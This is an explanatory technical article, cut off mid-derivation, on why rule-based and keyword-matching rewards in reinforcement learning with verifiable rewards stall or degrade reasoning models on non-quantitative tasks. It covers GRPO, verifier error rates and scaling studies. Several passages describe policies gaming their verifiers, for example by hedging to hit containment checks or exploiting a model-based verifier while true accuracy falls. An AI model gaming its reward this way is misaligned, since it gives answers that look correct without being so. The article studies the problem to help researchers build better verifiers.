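# Why rule-based and keyword-matching rewards stop improving reasoning models on non-quantitative tasks

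## How a rule turns a written answer into a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a computer can check. The model writes several answers to each question, an automatic check scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Most openly published reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, are trained this way. The method became known for its results in mathematics and programming, and developers have since applied it to medicine, law, economics and writing. Results in these fields are more mixed, and with the simplest checks, models stop improving and sometimes get worse as the training data grows. Much of the reason is the check itself, which may be only a few lines of code that compare two strings of words.

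### One step of training

The *policy* is the model being trained. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$. Each training question has a *reference answer* $y^*$, often from an exam key or an expert. The *verifier* assigns each answer a reward. It can be a second language model, but in the simplest design it is a fixed program that returns a number, called a *rule-based reward*.

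Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describe the usual procedure. The policy samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt. The verifier compares each answer with the reference and returns a reward $r_i$ of 0 or 1. A reward of 1 means little on a question that the policy always gets right, so the next step measures each answer against its own group. The result is the *group-relative advantage*:

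$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \delta}$$

An answer's advantage is positive if it scored above the group's mean and negative if it scored below. The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero when all the rewards are equal, in which case the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the update step, adds that the estimate is less informative when the group is small or its rewards vary little.

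The last step changes the policy's parameters $\theta$. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, use an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(w_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\right], \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

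The ratio $w_i$ is the probability of answer $y_i$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The objective increases when answers with positive $A_i$ become more likely and when answers with negative $A_i$ become less likely. Clipping removes any further gain once $w_i$ has moved a set distance from 1 in the favoured direction, which limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, weighted by $\beta$, penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model.

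Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, their first model trained this way, for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to following the required format, and did not depend on whether the reasoning was sound.

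Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare accepted answer more weight, even if the rule accepted it by mistake. If the verifier accepts 8 of 16 answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of +1 and each rejected one −1. If it accepts only 1 of 16, that answer has an advantage of about +3.9 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models after their initial pre-training, describes this as a bias towards questions that nearly every answer or almost no answer gets right. Some developers drop the standard deviation for that reason, although doing so also gives less weight to a rare correct answer on a hard question.

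The words of an answer affect this calculation only through the reward, $r_i$. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

### The rules

For mathematics, Guo and colleagues had the policy put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a program could find it and compare it with the reference. For code, a program runs the policy's solution on unit tests, each of which pairs an input with the expected output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common form of scoring in which the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails.

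Such checks are inexpensive, need no human annotators, and always give the same result for the same answer. Developers also thought them hard to game. Guo and colleagues did not use neural reward models (networks trained to predict how good an answer is) for reasoning tasks, because they had seen policies learn to exploit these models in large training runs and because retraining a reward model takes a lot of computing power. Gupta and Joshi report that the developers of another training method, PRIME, call exact match unhackable.

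Written answers need rules that compare words. *Exact match* gives a reward of 1 if the answer is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. In practice, a program first cleans up both strings, and the reward depends a good deal on how it does this. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), one checker accepts the policy's boxed answer f(x) = 2x, while a stricter one rejects it even though the formula is the same as the reference. Checkers for mathematics also use long lists of hand-written equivalences, but these lists can't cover every case. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer of "180 minutes" where the reference is "3 hours".

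*Containment* is more lenient. It gives a reward of 1 if the reference string occurs anywhere in the answer. Su, Yu and colleagues used this rule in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), in experiments on school mathematics and college exam questions, where accuracy eventually fell as they added training data.

*Keyword coverage* takes a list of important words from the reference and sets the reward to the share of them that appear in the answer. If three of four keywords appear, the reward is 0.75. A stricter version gives a reward only when all of them appear.

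*Jaccard overlap* compares whole vocabularies. Let $S_y$ be the set of distinct words in the answer and $S_{y^*}$ the set in the reference. Then

$$\mathrm{Jaccard}(y,y^*) = \frac{|S_y \cap S_{y^*}|}{|S_y \cup S_{y^*}|}$$

The score is 1 when both texts use exactly the same words and 0 when they share none. Every extra word in the answer increases the denominator, so long answers get lower scores.

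*ROUGE-L*, a measure from research on automatic summaries, is based on the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. If that series has $L$ words, the answer has $m$ and the reference has $n$, the usual combined score, F1, is $2L/(m+n)$.

Rewards like Jaccard and ROUGE-L, which can return any value between 0 and 1, are called *similarity rewards*. Su and colleagues tried Jaccard in place of containment, hoping for a finer signal than yes or no.

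### Two ways for a rule to be wrong

Let $r^*$ be the reward that the designer intended, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A *false negative* is a correct answer that the verifier rejects. A *false positive* is an incorrect answer that it accepts. Gupta and Joshi write the two error rates as

$$\rho^- = P(r=0 \mid r^*=1), \qquad \rho^+ = P(r=1 \mid r^*=0)$$

*Recall* is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, which equals $1-\rho^-$. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

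In *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning olympiad-level problem solving from textbooks, a rule-based checker accepted 739 of 6,720 sub-problem answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A language model then examined the 5,981 rejected answers and judged 1,753 of them equivalent to the reference. By those verdicts, 2,492 answers were correct and the rule found 739 of them, a recall of 29.65%. Its precision is 1 only by assumption, because the second model never checked the answers that the rule had accepted. The rule and the model agreed on 73.91% of the answers, even though the rule missed about seven in ten of the correct ones.

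StudyBench's developers nevertheless use the rule alone as the training reward and reserve the language model for evaluation. They prefer a verifier that rarely rewards a wrong answer, even if it often fails to reward a right one. The common checkers for mathematics show the same imbalance to a lesser degree. Huang and colleagues measured precision above 99% for three of them, and an average recall of 86%.

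If such errors were random, the average difference in reward between a correct and an incorrect answer would shrink from 1 to $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. For the StudyBench checker, $J$ is about 0.3, again assuming no false positives. The reward would still favor correct answers on average, though weakly, and more training could make up for some of the loss. But the errors of a rule that compares words are not random, because they depend on how the policy phrases its answer, and training changes that phrasing. If the policy can learn to produce a false positive, the rule has an *exploitable error*.

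### One question and three answers

Suppose an economics exam asks why the price of grain rose in a certain year, and the reference answer is "reduced supply with unchanged demand". The policy produces three answers:

(a) "less grain reached the market while people wanted just as much"

(b) "unchanged supply with reduced demand"

(c) "reduced supply with unchanged demand or increased demand or hoarding"

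Answer (a) is correct. Answer (b) is wrong because a fall in demand with steady supply would lower the price. Answer (c) hedges by offering three explanations, one of which contradicts the reference, and leaves the examiner to pick. A careful marker would accept only (a). With "reduced", "supply", "unchanged" and "demand" as keywords, the rules return the following rewards.

| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Containment | Keyword coverage | Jaccard | ROUGE-L F1 |
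|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) paraphrase | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (b) reversal | no | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| (c) hedge | no | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.67 |

Answer (a) shares no word with the reference, so it scores 0 in every column, a false negative under all five rules. A synonym list would help a little by matching "less" to "reduced", but no list of single words would match "people wanted just as much" to "unchanged demand".

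Answer (b) uses the same five words as the reference in a different order, so its Jaccard score is 5/5 and its keyword coverage is complete. Only rules that depend on word order give it less than full credit. The longest common subsequence is "supply with demand", three words, which gives a ROUGE-L score of 6/10. A yes-or-no reward based on ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the reversal.

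Answer (c) contains the whole reference string, so containment returns 1. It has ten words, eight of them distinct, and five of those eight occur in the reference, so its Jaccard score is 5/8. The longest common subsequence is the full reference, so its ROUGE-L score is 10/15. This false positive is the most worrying because it can occur on any question of this type. A policy that lists several likely causes in textbook wording will sometimes include the reference string, and containment does not penalise the extra text.

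We can see how these numbers would affect training by adding a fourth answer that repeats the reference word for word and computing the advantages within this group of four, with $\delta$ set to zero.

| Verifier | (a) paraphrase | (b) reversal | (c) hedge | Verbatim reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful marker | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Exact match | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
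| Containment | −1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Keyword coverage | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Jaccard | −1.61 | +0.84 | −0.08 | +0.84 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | −1.57 | +0.09 | +0.28 | +1.20 |

Every rule pushes the correct paraphrase down. Keyword coverage and the two similarity rewards rank it last of the four answers, so these seemingly more forgiving rules penalize independent wording more than exact match does. Under Jaccard, the reversed answer gains as much as the other correct answer. Exact match rewards neither wrong answer, and its only error is scoring the correct paraphrase as wrong. One invented group is not evidence of how often such cases occur in real training, but it shows that the direction of the error depends on the rule, and that moving from a strict rule to a lenient one need not reduce the damage.

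### Three kinds of non-quantitative task

Whether a rule can score an answer depends more on the answer's form, and on whether there is a reference to compare it with, than on the subject of the question. *General-Reasoner* (2025), which trains models on questions from many fields, found that economics questions tend to have structured answers such as multiple choice, and that a rule-based checker comes closer to a model-based one on these than it does in physics or engineering. By contrast, the school mathematics problems that Su and colleagues collected have free-form reference answers, many of which include explanations or cover several sub-questions.

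The grain question is one of the tasks with a *short answer and many wordings*, as are questions that ask for the name of a disease, the cause of an event or the legal ground for a claim. Su and colleagues built a large set of such questions from ExamQA, a collection of Chinese multiple-choice college exam questions, by removing the wrong options and keeping the text of the right one as the reference. All five rules can run on these questions, and all five can make the errors in the table. According to Su and colleagues, only 45.4% of questions across many subjects have a single-term answer that a rule can verify. Even among their mathematics problems, the share is only 60.3%. General-Reasoner also found that false negatives were most common where the answer was a list or a string of words.

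Tasks with a *long answer and a reference* include explanations, case analyses and summaries. In the test sets of GSM8K and MATH, two standard collections of mathematics problems, reference answers average 1 and 1.3 words. In the school mathematics data of Su and colleagues, they average between 33.7 and 53.9 words, depending on the school level. Hardly any policy will reproduce fifty words exactly, so exact match and containment return 0 for nearly every answer, good or bad. Keyword coverage, Jaccard and ROUGE-L still produce varied scores, but length distorts the last two. If a reference has fifty distinct words and a correct answer consists of ten of them in the same order, the answer scores 10/50, or 0.2, on Jaccard and 20/60, or 0.33, on ROUGE-L. A longer answer that used more of the reference's words but got the reasoning wrong could easily score higher.

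In *work with no reference*, such as a story, a speech or personal advice, none of the five rules has anything to compare the answer with. A program can still count words or look for a phrase that the prompt demanded, but those checks measure compliance with an instruction, not the quality of the writing. Scoring a story by its overlap with a sample story would reward resemblance to that sample, which is only one of countless good stories. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *DARL* that writing tasks in general allow many plausible answers, and that verifiers for them are difficult and expensive to build by hand. For tasks without a reliable reward signal, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 did not try to write a rule. They had people create examples for the model to imitate, and they limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

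## What happens when rule-based rewards are scaled up

Testing whether more data can make up for an imperfect rule's mistakes requires two measurements. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls them the *verifier reward*, the average reward the training verifier gives the policy's answers, and the *oracle reward*, the average a perfect verifier would give the same answers. Training optimizes the verifier reward, while the oracle reward measures how good the answers are. Where no perfect verifier exists, researchers estimate the oracle reward with a separate test set and a stronger judge.

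### Saturation, degradation and slow learning

*Saturation* means that independently measured quality stops rising as training continues, and *degradation* means that it falls. Every training run eventually levels off, because the model reaches its limit or has learned all it can from the questions. A flat curve is therefore evidence against a rule only if a better verifier improves the same policy further on the same questions. Egashira and colleagues include this comparison in their definition of a plateau, in which quality rises but settles below the level that a perfect verifier would have produced.

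Slow learning can look like saturation if a run ends too early. Egashira and colleagues trained small models on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can compute the right answer, and deliberately damaged the verifier in several ways. In one test, the verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common piece of formula notation. The policy first stopped using the notation and then, after this delay, reached about the same final accuracy as one trained with the undamaged verifier.

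A rising training reward does not show that a model's answers are improving. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares several rewards for models that answer questions by searching. With word overlap (F1) as the only reward, the training reward peaked at 0.314, and the best rate of exact matches with the reference answer was 21.9%. Adding a minimum reward of 0.1 for any well-formed answer raised the peak reward to 0.358, but the best exact-match rate was 20.5%. The policy was being rewarded for wrong answers in the right format. Huang and colleagues found a wider gap in a mathematics run that used a small language model as part of the verifier. By step 400, the training reward had moved well away from the reward that GPT-4o, a much stronger judge, gave the same policy.

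An independent test can also make a model look much worse than it is, if the score depends on how the model presents its answers. In *SanSi* (2026), one round of training cut a model's exact-match score from 32.5 to 9.6, although a grader counted about as many answers correct as before (37.5%, compared with 37.0%). The answers had become twice as long, and an added detail, such as the year in "Dr. Socrates (1935)", breaks an exact match with "Dr. Socrates".

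### The scaling experiment

The main evidence on scaling comes from Su and colleagues, who trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of Chinese exam questions that GPT-4o-mini had translated into English. The multi-subject set, the free-text version of ExamQA, has 638,000 college questions in at least 48 subjects, with medicine, law and economics among the most common. They kept 6,000 of these questions for testing. The mathematics set has 773,000 school problems, with 3,000 test problems for each of three school levels.

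The algorithm was RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out. The policy writes $G$ answers to a question (four in this case), and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

If the verifier accepts one of four answers, that answer gets an advantage of +1 and the other three get −1/3 each. Su and colleagues also rescaled the rewards by the mean and standard deviation of the batch and added a small penalty for drifting from the original model. In their listed settings, the policy goes through the training questions once.

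The rule-based reward checked for containment. For comparison, Su and colleagues also trained with a learned verifier, a 7-billion-parameter model that judges whether an answer agrees with the reference. They increased the training data from 20,000 to 100,000 questions. The table shows the percentage of test answers that a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged correct.

| Training questions | Multi-subject, rule | Multi-subject, learned verifier | Mathematics, rule | Mathematics, learned verifier |
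|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 15.0 | 15.0 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| 20,000 | 26.2 | 30.8 | 58.2 | 63.4 |
| 40,000 | 24.0 | 32.4 | 62.1 | 64.1 |
| 60,000 | 20.1 | 33.3 | 63.1 | 63.6 |
| 80,000 | 18.0 | 34.6 | 61.4 | 64.8 |
| 100,000 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 51.7 | 65.0 |

On the multi-subject questions, accuracy with the rule-based reward peaked at 20,000 training examples and fell at every size after that. By 100,000 questions, the policy had lost 9.3 of the 11.2 points it had gained. At 60,000, it already scored below a model that Su and colleagues had fine-tuned to reproduce 30,000 reference answers, which reached 23.1%. Accuracy fell by between 9.5 and 10.9 points in science and engineering, the social sciences, the humanities and the applied sciences. In the applied sciences it ended at 13.4%, nearly the same as the untrained model's 13.3%.

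In mathematics, by contrast, accuracy under the rule rose until 60,000 questions, when it was only half a point below the learned verifier's. On the high-school problems, the rule was then ahead, 56.8% to 53.2%. Mathematics accuracy under the rule slipped slightly at 80,000 questions and fell 9.7 points over the last 20,000, though it remained 8.3 points above the untrained model's. By the definitions above, the rule's results end in degradation on both the mathematics and multi-subject data. The learned verifier's mathematics results are closer to saturation, with a total gain of 1.6 points from five times as much data, while its multi-subject results were still rising.

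These falls are probably not due to chance. With 6,000 test questions, the sampling error of each multi-subject figure is only about half a point. Variation between training runs may be larger, and Su and colleagues give one figure for each size, with no repeats. Their main experiments allow a rough check, because they include a run with the same algorithm and learned verifier on 30,000 multi-subject questions. It scored 28.1%, about three and a half points below what the neighbouring rows of the table would suggest. The learned verifier's total gain of 4.2 points is not much larger than that discrepancy, although the steady rise over five sizes makes chance a less likely explanation. The rule's losses, 9.3 points on the multi-subject questions and 11.4 from the peak in mathematics, are roughly three times as large as the discrepancy.

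The amount of data may not be the cause of the decline. Training makes one pass through the questions, so more questions also mean more updates, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Su and colleagues also leave it unclear whether the five sizes are separate runs or successive stages of one run. If they are stages, a single late failure could explain the whole drop in mathematics.

The rule also did worse than the learned verifier on two other collections, NaturalReasoning, whose reference answers come from a language model, and WebInstruct, whose questions come from web text. After training on 30,000 questions from each, policies trained with the rule scored 29.4% on NaturalReasoning and 33.9% on WebInstruct, while those trained with the learned verifier scored 39.8% and 44.0%. Su and colleagues call this an out-of-distribution test because the learned verifier was built from other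 data, but the policies were trained and tested on questions from the same collections. Each comparison used only one training size, so the comparisons don't show whether the rule's results would have fallen with more data.

### Why accuracy might have fallen

Su and colleagues describe the rule's results as unstable but do not explain why. They report neither the training reward nor any answers from late in training, so any explanation has to be inferred from their set-up.

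One possible explanation is that the rule and the evaluator check different parts of the answer. The rule searches the whole answer for the reference, while the evaluator receives only the last non-empty line. If the policy names the right disease in its second line and ends with a general remark about treatment, the rule gives the full reward but the evaluator marks the answer wrong. The rule doesn't require the conclusion to come last, so the policy could drift away from putting it there, and measured accuracy would then fall even if the policy had lost no knowledge. The learned verifier also receives only the last line, so training with it rewards policies for finishing with the answer. The experiment therefore changes both the kind of judge and the part of the answer it judges.

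The paper's figures suggest that a response's layout or length strongly affects this evaluator's scores. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a much larger model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, scored 26.6% on the school mathematics problems, while the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.4%. The larger model is unlikely to know less school mathematics. More likely, its last line often lacked a usable answer, or a length limit cut it off before it finished. The limit in the paper's training runs was 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is short for a model of this type. Su and colleagues instead take the low scores of strong models as a sign that the questions are hard.

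The evaluator is instructed to reject ambiguous answers, so it would also mark down a policy that had learned to hedge. In that case, the fall in score would reflect a real loss of quality.

A third possibility is that training broke down. The sudden drop in mathematics after 80,000 questions looks more like a breakdown than a gradual change in how the model answers. The learned verifier's runs did not break down on the same questions, which suggests that the rule contributed, though one failed run would be enough to produce the drop. A record of the training reward would help explain it. If the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, the policy had found answers that satisfied the rule but failed the evaluator. If the reward also fell, the policy was losing the ability to satisfy even the rule. Grading the late answers in full, instead of by their last lines, would then separate correct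 answers given in the wrong place from wrong answers.

Rejected correct answers (false negatives) must also have played some part. One ExamQA question quotes a passage from the *Tao Te Ching* about knowing the world without leaving the house and asks what view it expresses. The reference answer is "denies the decisive role of practice in understanding". The policy earns the reward only if it produces those eight words in that order, even though the English wording is partly an accident of machine translation. False negatives can easily explain why the policy learns less than it should, but they are a weaker explanation for the later fall in accuracy. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, false negatives delayed learning, while false positives did the lasting damage. That finding may not carry over to ExamQA, because the policy in those experiments could avoid false negatives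 by changing its notation, and no policy can reliably guess a translator's wording.

Reference length may explain why the multi-subject series turned down earlier than the mathematics series, though two datasets are too few to confirm it. About 60% of the mathematics problems have a single-term answer. If that share holds in the test set, the references for the others must average about 100 words. Hardly any answer will contain a reference that long, so these questions barely change the policy. Fewer than half of the multi-subject questions have single-term answers, and the references for the others are often short phrases. A correct answer that paraphrases the phrase goes unrewarded, while a rambling answer that happens to include it is rewarded, so these questions can push the policy in the wrong direction.

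### The evaluator and the choice of model

Su and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to grade the tests in this experiment, and they also trained the learned verifier, a smaller model, on 160,000 of Qwen's judgements. The policies that did best had therefore been trained to satisfy a verifier that imitates the test grader. If the grader tends to accept certain wrong answers, the verifier probably does too.

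Su and colleagues partly address this concern by comparing the evaluator's verdicts with those of GPT-4o, a model from a different developer. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was high, at 0.86 on the mathematics problems and 0.88 on the multi-subject questions. But they do not say which policy wrote the answers for this comparison, and agreement on ordinary answers may not carry over to answers from a policy that has trained for a long time against one judge. If both judges received only the last line, they would also both miss an answer given earlier, so their agreement would not help with the layout problem.

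The shared origin of the evaluator and the learned verifier mainly affects the comparison between the two methods, where it may exaggerate the learned verifier's lead. It cannot easily explain the decline among the policies trained with the rule-based reward, because the same evaluator graded all of them and the rule was not learned from it.

The choice of policy is harder to defend, because every policy began as Qwen2.5-7B. A larger model, or one that had already learned to finish with a clear answer, might have degraded later or not at all. Su and colleagues also ran the scaling experiment only with RLOO. They tried two other training algorithms on 30,000 questions, and the rule-based reward did worse than the learned verifier with both.

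### Other evidence on rules and scale

*General-Reasoner* comes closest to an independent test. It compares a rule with a model-based verifier for training Qwen3-4B-Base, a smaller and newer model, on questions from many fields. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects, the policy trained with the rule levelled off at about 58% near step 60, while the one trained with the model-based verifier reached about 60% by step 120. This counts as saturation under the definition above, since a better verifier took the same model further, but the difference is only about two points and the paper reports no decline.

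Several features of the set-up could have prevented a decline. The developers had selected questions with short, clearly checkable answers. Their reward also scores only a final answer that a program extracts from the text. It subtracts 0.5 if the program finds no answer, and up to 0.5 if an accepted answer differs in length from the reference. A policy therefore gains little from padding its answer or listing alternatives. Su and colleagues, by contrast, used no format rewards. The run may also have been too short for a decline to appear, or a multiple-choice test may be unable to detect a loss in free-text answers.

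Performance can plateau for reasons other than faulty matching. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a search agent that earned a reward only when its final answer matched the reference. Its performance rose, levelled off around step 2,000 and stayed below that of Search-R1, a smaller published agent. The guide attributes this to a reward that gave no guidance about intermediate steps and to the growing number of questions on which every sampled answer got the same reward. Both problems would remain even if the rule recognized every correct answer, so a plateau alone is weak evidence that the rule is misjudging answers.

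Comparisons between question types are better evidence that matching is part of the problem. *RLPR* (2025) scores verifiers on how well they separate correct answers from incorrect ones. A rule-based verifier scored 0.95 on mathematical prompts but 0.61 on general ones, where the score was lower mainly because it missed correct answers in ordinary language. Adding general questions to the training data improved results by 1.9 and 4.3 points on two tests of mathematics and science with the paper's own reward, but training on such questions with the rule-based verifier gave noticeably worse results.

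*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds the same contrast within mathematics. On DeepScaleR, a set of problems whose answers are mostly numbers, a rule and a strong model-based verifier produced policies of similar quality. On problems whose answers are complex mathematical expressions, the choice of verifier made a large difference. This pattern would be expected if the rule's errors were limiting the policy.

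None of these comparisons reproduces the steady decline that Su and colleagues found, and one is evidence against the idea that their base model cannot tolerate long training with a rule-based reward. Huang and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, for 700 steps on Skywork-OR1, a mathematics dataset. The rule produced a weaker policy than a general-purpose model-based verifier, mainly because the rule failed to recognize more correct answers. The worst policy, clearly, was trained with a different model-based verifier, which it learned to exploit.

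## Correct answers that the rule rejects

The most common error of a rule that compares an answer with a reference is to reject a correct answer. These false negatives occur even in mathematics, where a correct answer can be written in relatively few ways, and they are much more common when the answer is a phrase or a sentence.

### Why free text multiplies the misses

Suppose the reference answer to a medical question gives a diagnosis, its cause and a first treatment. If each part has five acceptable wordings and the parts can come in any order, there are 5³ × 6 = 750 ways to write the correct answer, and exact match accepts only one of them. A more flexible rule that recognises each part 80% of the time would still accept only about 51% (0.8³) of correct answers, if its misses on the three parts are independent.

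Rules can also reject correct answers that differ from the reference in units or level of detail. Huang and colleagues give the example of a checker that rejected 45° because the reference was π/4. The two are equal if the question asks for an angle, but the checker compares the answers without using the question. Similarly, if the reference is "bacterial pneumonia" and the policy answers "pneumonia", a grader needs the question to decide whether the shorter answer is enough.

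Many questions also have several valid answers. If an exam asks for one drug that lowers blood pressure, dozens of answers are correct, but the reference may name only one. Better matching can't help, because the other drugs are missing from the reference. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers collected a model's wrong answers to train on deliberately false labels. Of these answers, 16.4% were correct but had been marked wrong, either because the reference was incomplete or because the equivalence check had failed.

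### How often rules miss a correct answer

To measure recall, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, had several models answer them, and used GPT-4o to label each answer as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators (kappa of 0.93). They later repeated the test on WebInstruct-Verified, a general-science dataset that includes physics and finance. The table shows the percentage of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's correct answers that each of three common checkers accepted.

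| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 58 |
| Hugging Face | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 47 |

The VERL checker, which mostly compares strings, averaged 86% recall on mathematics. The other two checkers, which parse formulas and can recognise some equivalent expressions, averaged 92% and 93%. Parsing formulas is less useful when answers contain ordinary words, and on general science even the best checker missed 42% of the correct answers. Precision was at least 98% throughout.

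Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models. The Hugging Face checker averaged 92% on answers from models that write long chains of reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because strong models solve harder questions, whose answers are more difficult to match. The study compared different finished models, so it doesn't show that recall falls while one model trains.

Some correct answers are rejected because of how developers configured the checker. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures. Developers can fix these faults, so they are less of a concern than the rejection of correct answers that use different words from the reference.

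*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined answers rejected by a checker called Prime Verifier. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems, and 226,000 of the answers had the right format but failed the checker. Two language models reviewed them and agreed that 87,000 of these answers (38.5%) were correct. A manual check of 200 of those 87,000 found that the models had misjudged one.

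The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not of all the correct answers. The model wrote about a million answers, and the rule could have accepted at most about 774,000 of them. Since it also rejected 87,000 correct answers, its recall was about 90% at best, which is close to the figures from Huang and colleagues. Although these were all mathematics problems, the most common cause of a false negative was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

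Xu and colleagues also tracked false negatives during training, on 5,000 hard problems. In the early stages, the rule marked every answer in the group wrong for half of the problems, while the language models did so for only 35%. For the 15% in between, the policy had solved the problem at least once but learned nothing from it, because every answer in the group got a reward of 0. By the end, 47% to 51% of the problems had produced at least one false negative. Xu and colleagues take this rise as a sign that the policy was trying new answer formats, but the count is cumulative, so it could not have fallen.

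### What better recall adds in training

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of correcting some of the false negatives by training with a *hybrid verifier*, which applies the rule first and consults a language model only when the rule rejects an answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, using the Hugging Face checker either alone or together with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 41.0% before training, 55.0% with the rule and 57.3% with the hybrid, and more training did not close the gap between the two methods. The hybrid added 25.7% to the training time.

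The gap was larger on WebInstruct-Verified, where the same rule has a recall of 47%. Huang and colleagues tested these policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The untrained model scored 36.4%, the policy trained with the rule 41.4%, and the policy trained with a hybrid verifier 45.0%. The 3.6-point difference between the two trained policies is about seven questions, so it is weak evidence that false negatives do more harm as recall falls.

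Xu and colleagues built a small verifier, TinyV, by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 159,000 labelled answers. Like the hybrid, it re-examines only the answers that the rule rejects. With TinyV, average accuracy on four tests rose from 51.82% to 54.46% for one base model and from 57.17% to 59.97% for another. Training took 6% longer.

Most of the gain came from one test, HardVerify-Math, whose 250 questions Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check. The first model improved by ten points on this test, from 58.64% to 68.68%, but by an average of only 0.2 points on the other three. Differences in grading may explain some of this gap. A language model graded HardVerify-Math, while Prime Verifier, the rule used as the training reward, graded the other three. If models trained with TinyV write more answers that the rule can't recognise, these three tests understate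 their accuracy. The training questions also favoured TinyV, because Xu and colleagues had selected questions on which the rule was known to fail.

### A model of random errors

The simplest mathematical model treats the verifier's errors as random. With a false negative rate of $\rho^-$ and a false positive rate of $\rho^+$, a correct answer earns an average reward of $1-\rho^-$ and an incorrect one $\rho^+$. A single formula covers both cases:

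$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^* = \rho^+ + J\,r^*$$

If a share $c$ of the group is correct, the expected mean reward is $\rho^+ + Jc$. Subtracting this mean from each answer's reward leaves an average advantage of $J(r^*-c)$. The false positive rate $\rho^+$ affects this advantage only through $J$, the factor by which the rule's errors shrink the whole learning signal.

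For a rule with a recall of 0.47 and no false positives, $J = 0.47$. If half of the answers in a group are correct, a perfect verifier gives correct answers an advantage of +0.5 and incorrect ones −0.5, before dividing by the standard deviation. With this rule, the average advantages are +0.235 and −0.235. The policy still moves in the right direction, but it learns less than half as much from each update.

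GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, which the errors change too. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference in average advantage between correct and incorrect answers is then $J/\sigma$. For a recall of 0.47, this formula gives the following values.

| Policy's accuracy | Difference, perfect verifier | Difference, recall 0.47 | Share of signal kept |
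|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 2.22 | 67% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.11 | 55% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 0.95 | 29% |

False negatives do more harm as the policy improves. When nine out of ten answers are correct, a perfect verifier rejects only the wrong one, which gets a large negative advantage. A rule with a recall of 0.47 also rejects about five of the correct ones, so progress slows early.

Rad and colleagues turn the formula into a prediction for a whole training run. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer and $\eta$ the learning rate. In the simplest version, with one correct and one wrong type of answer, $p$ changes over time as

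$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

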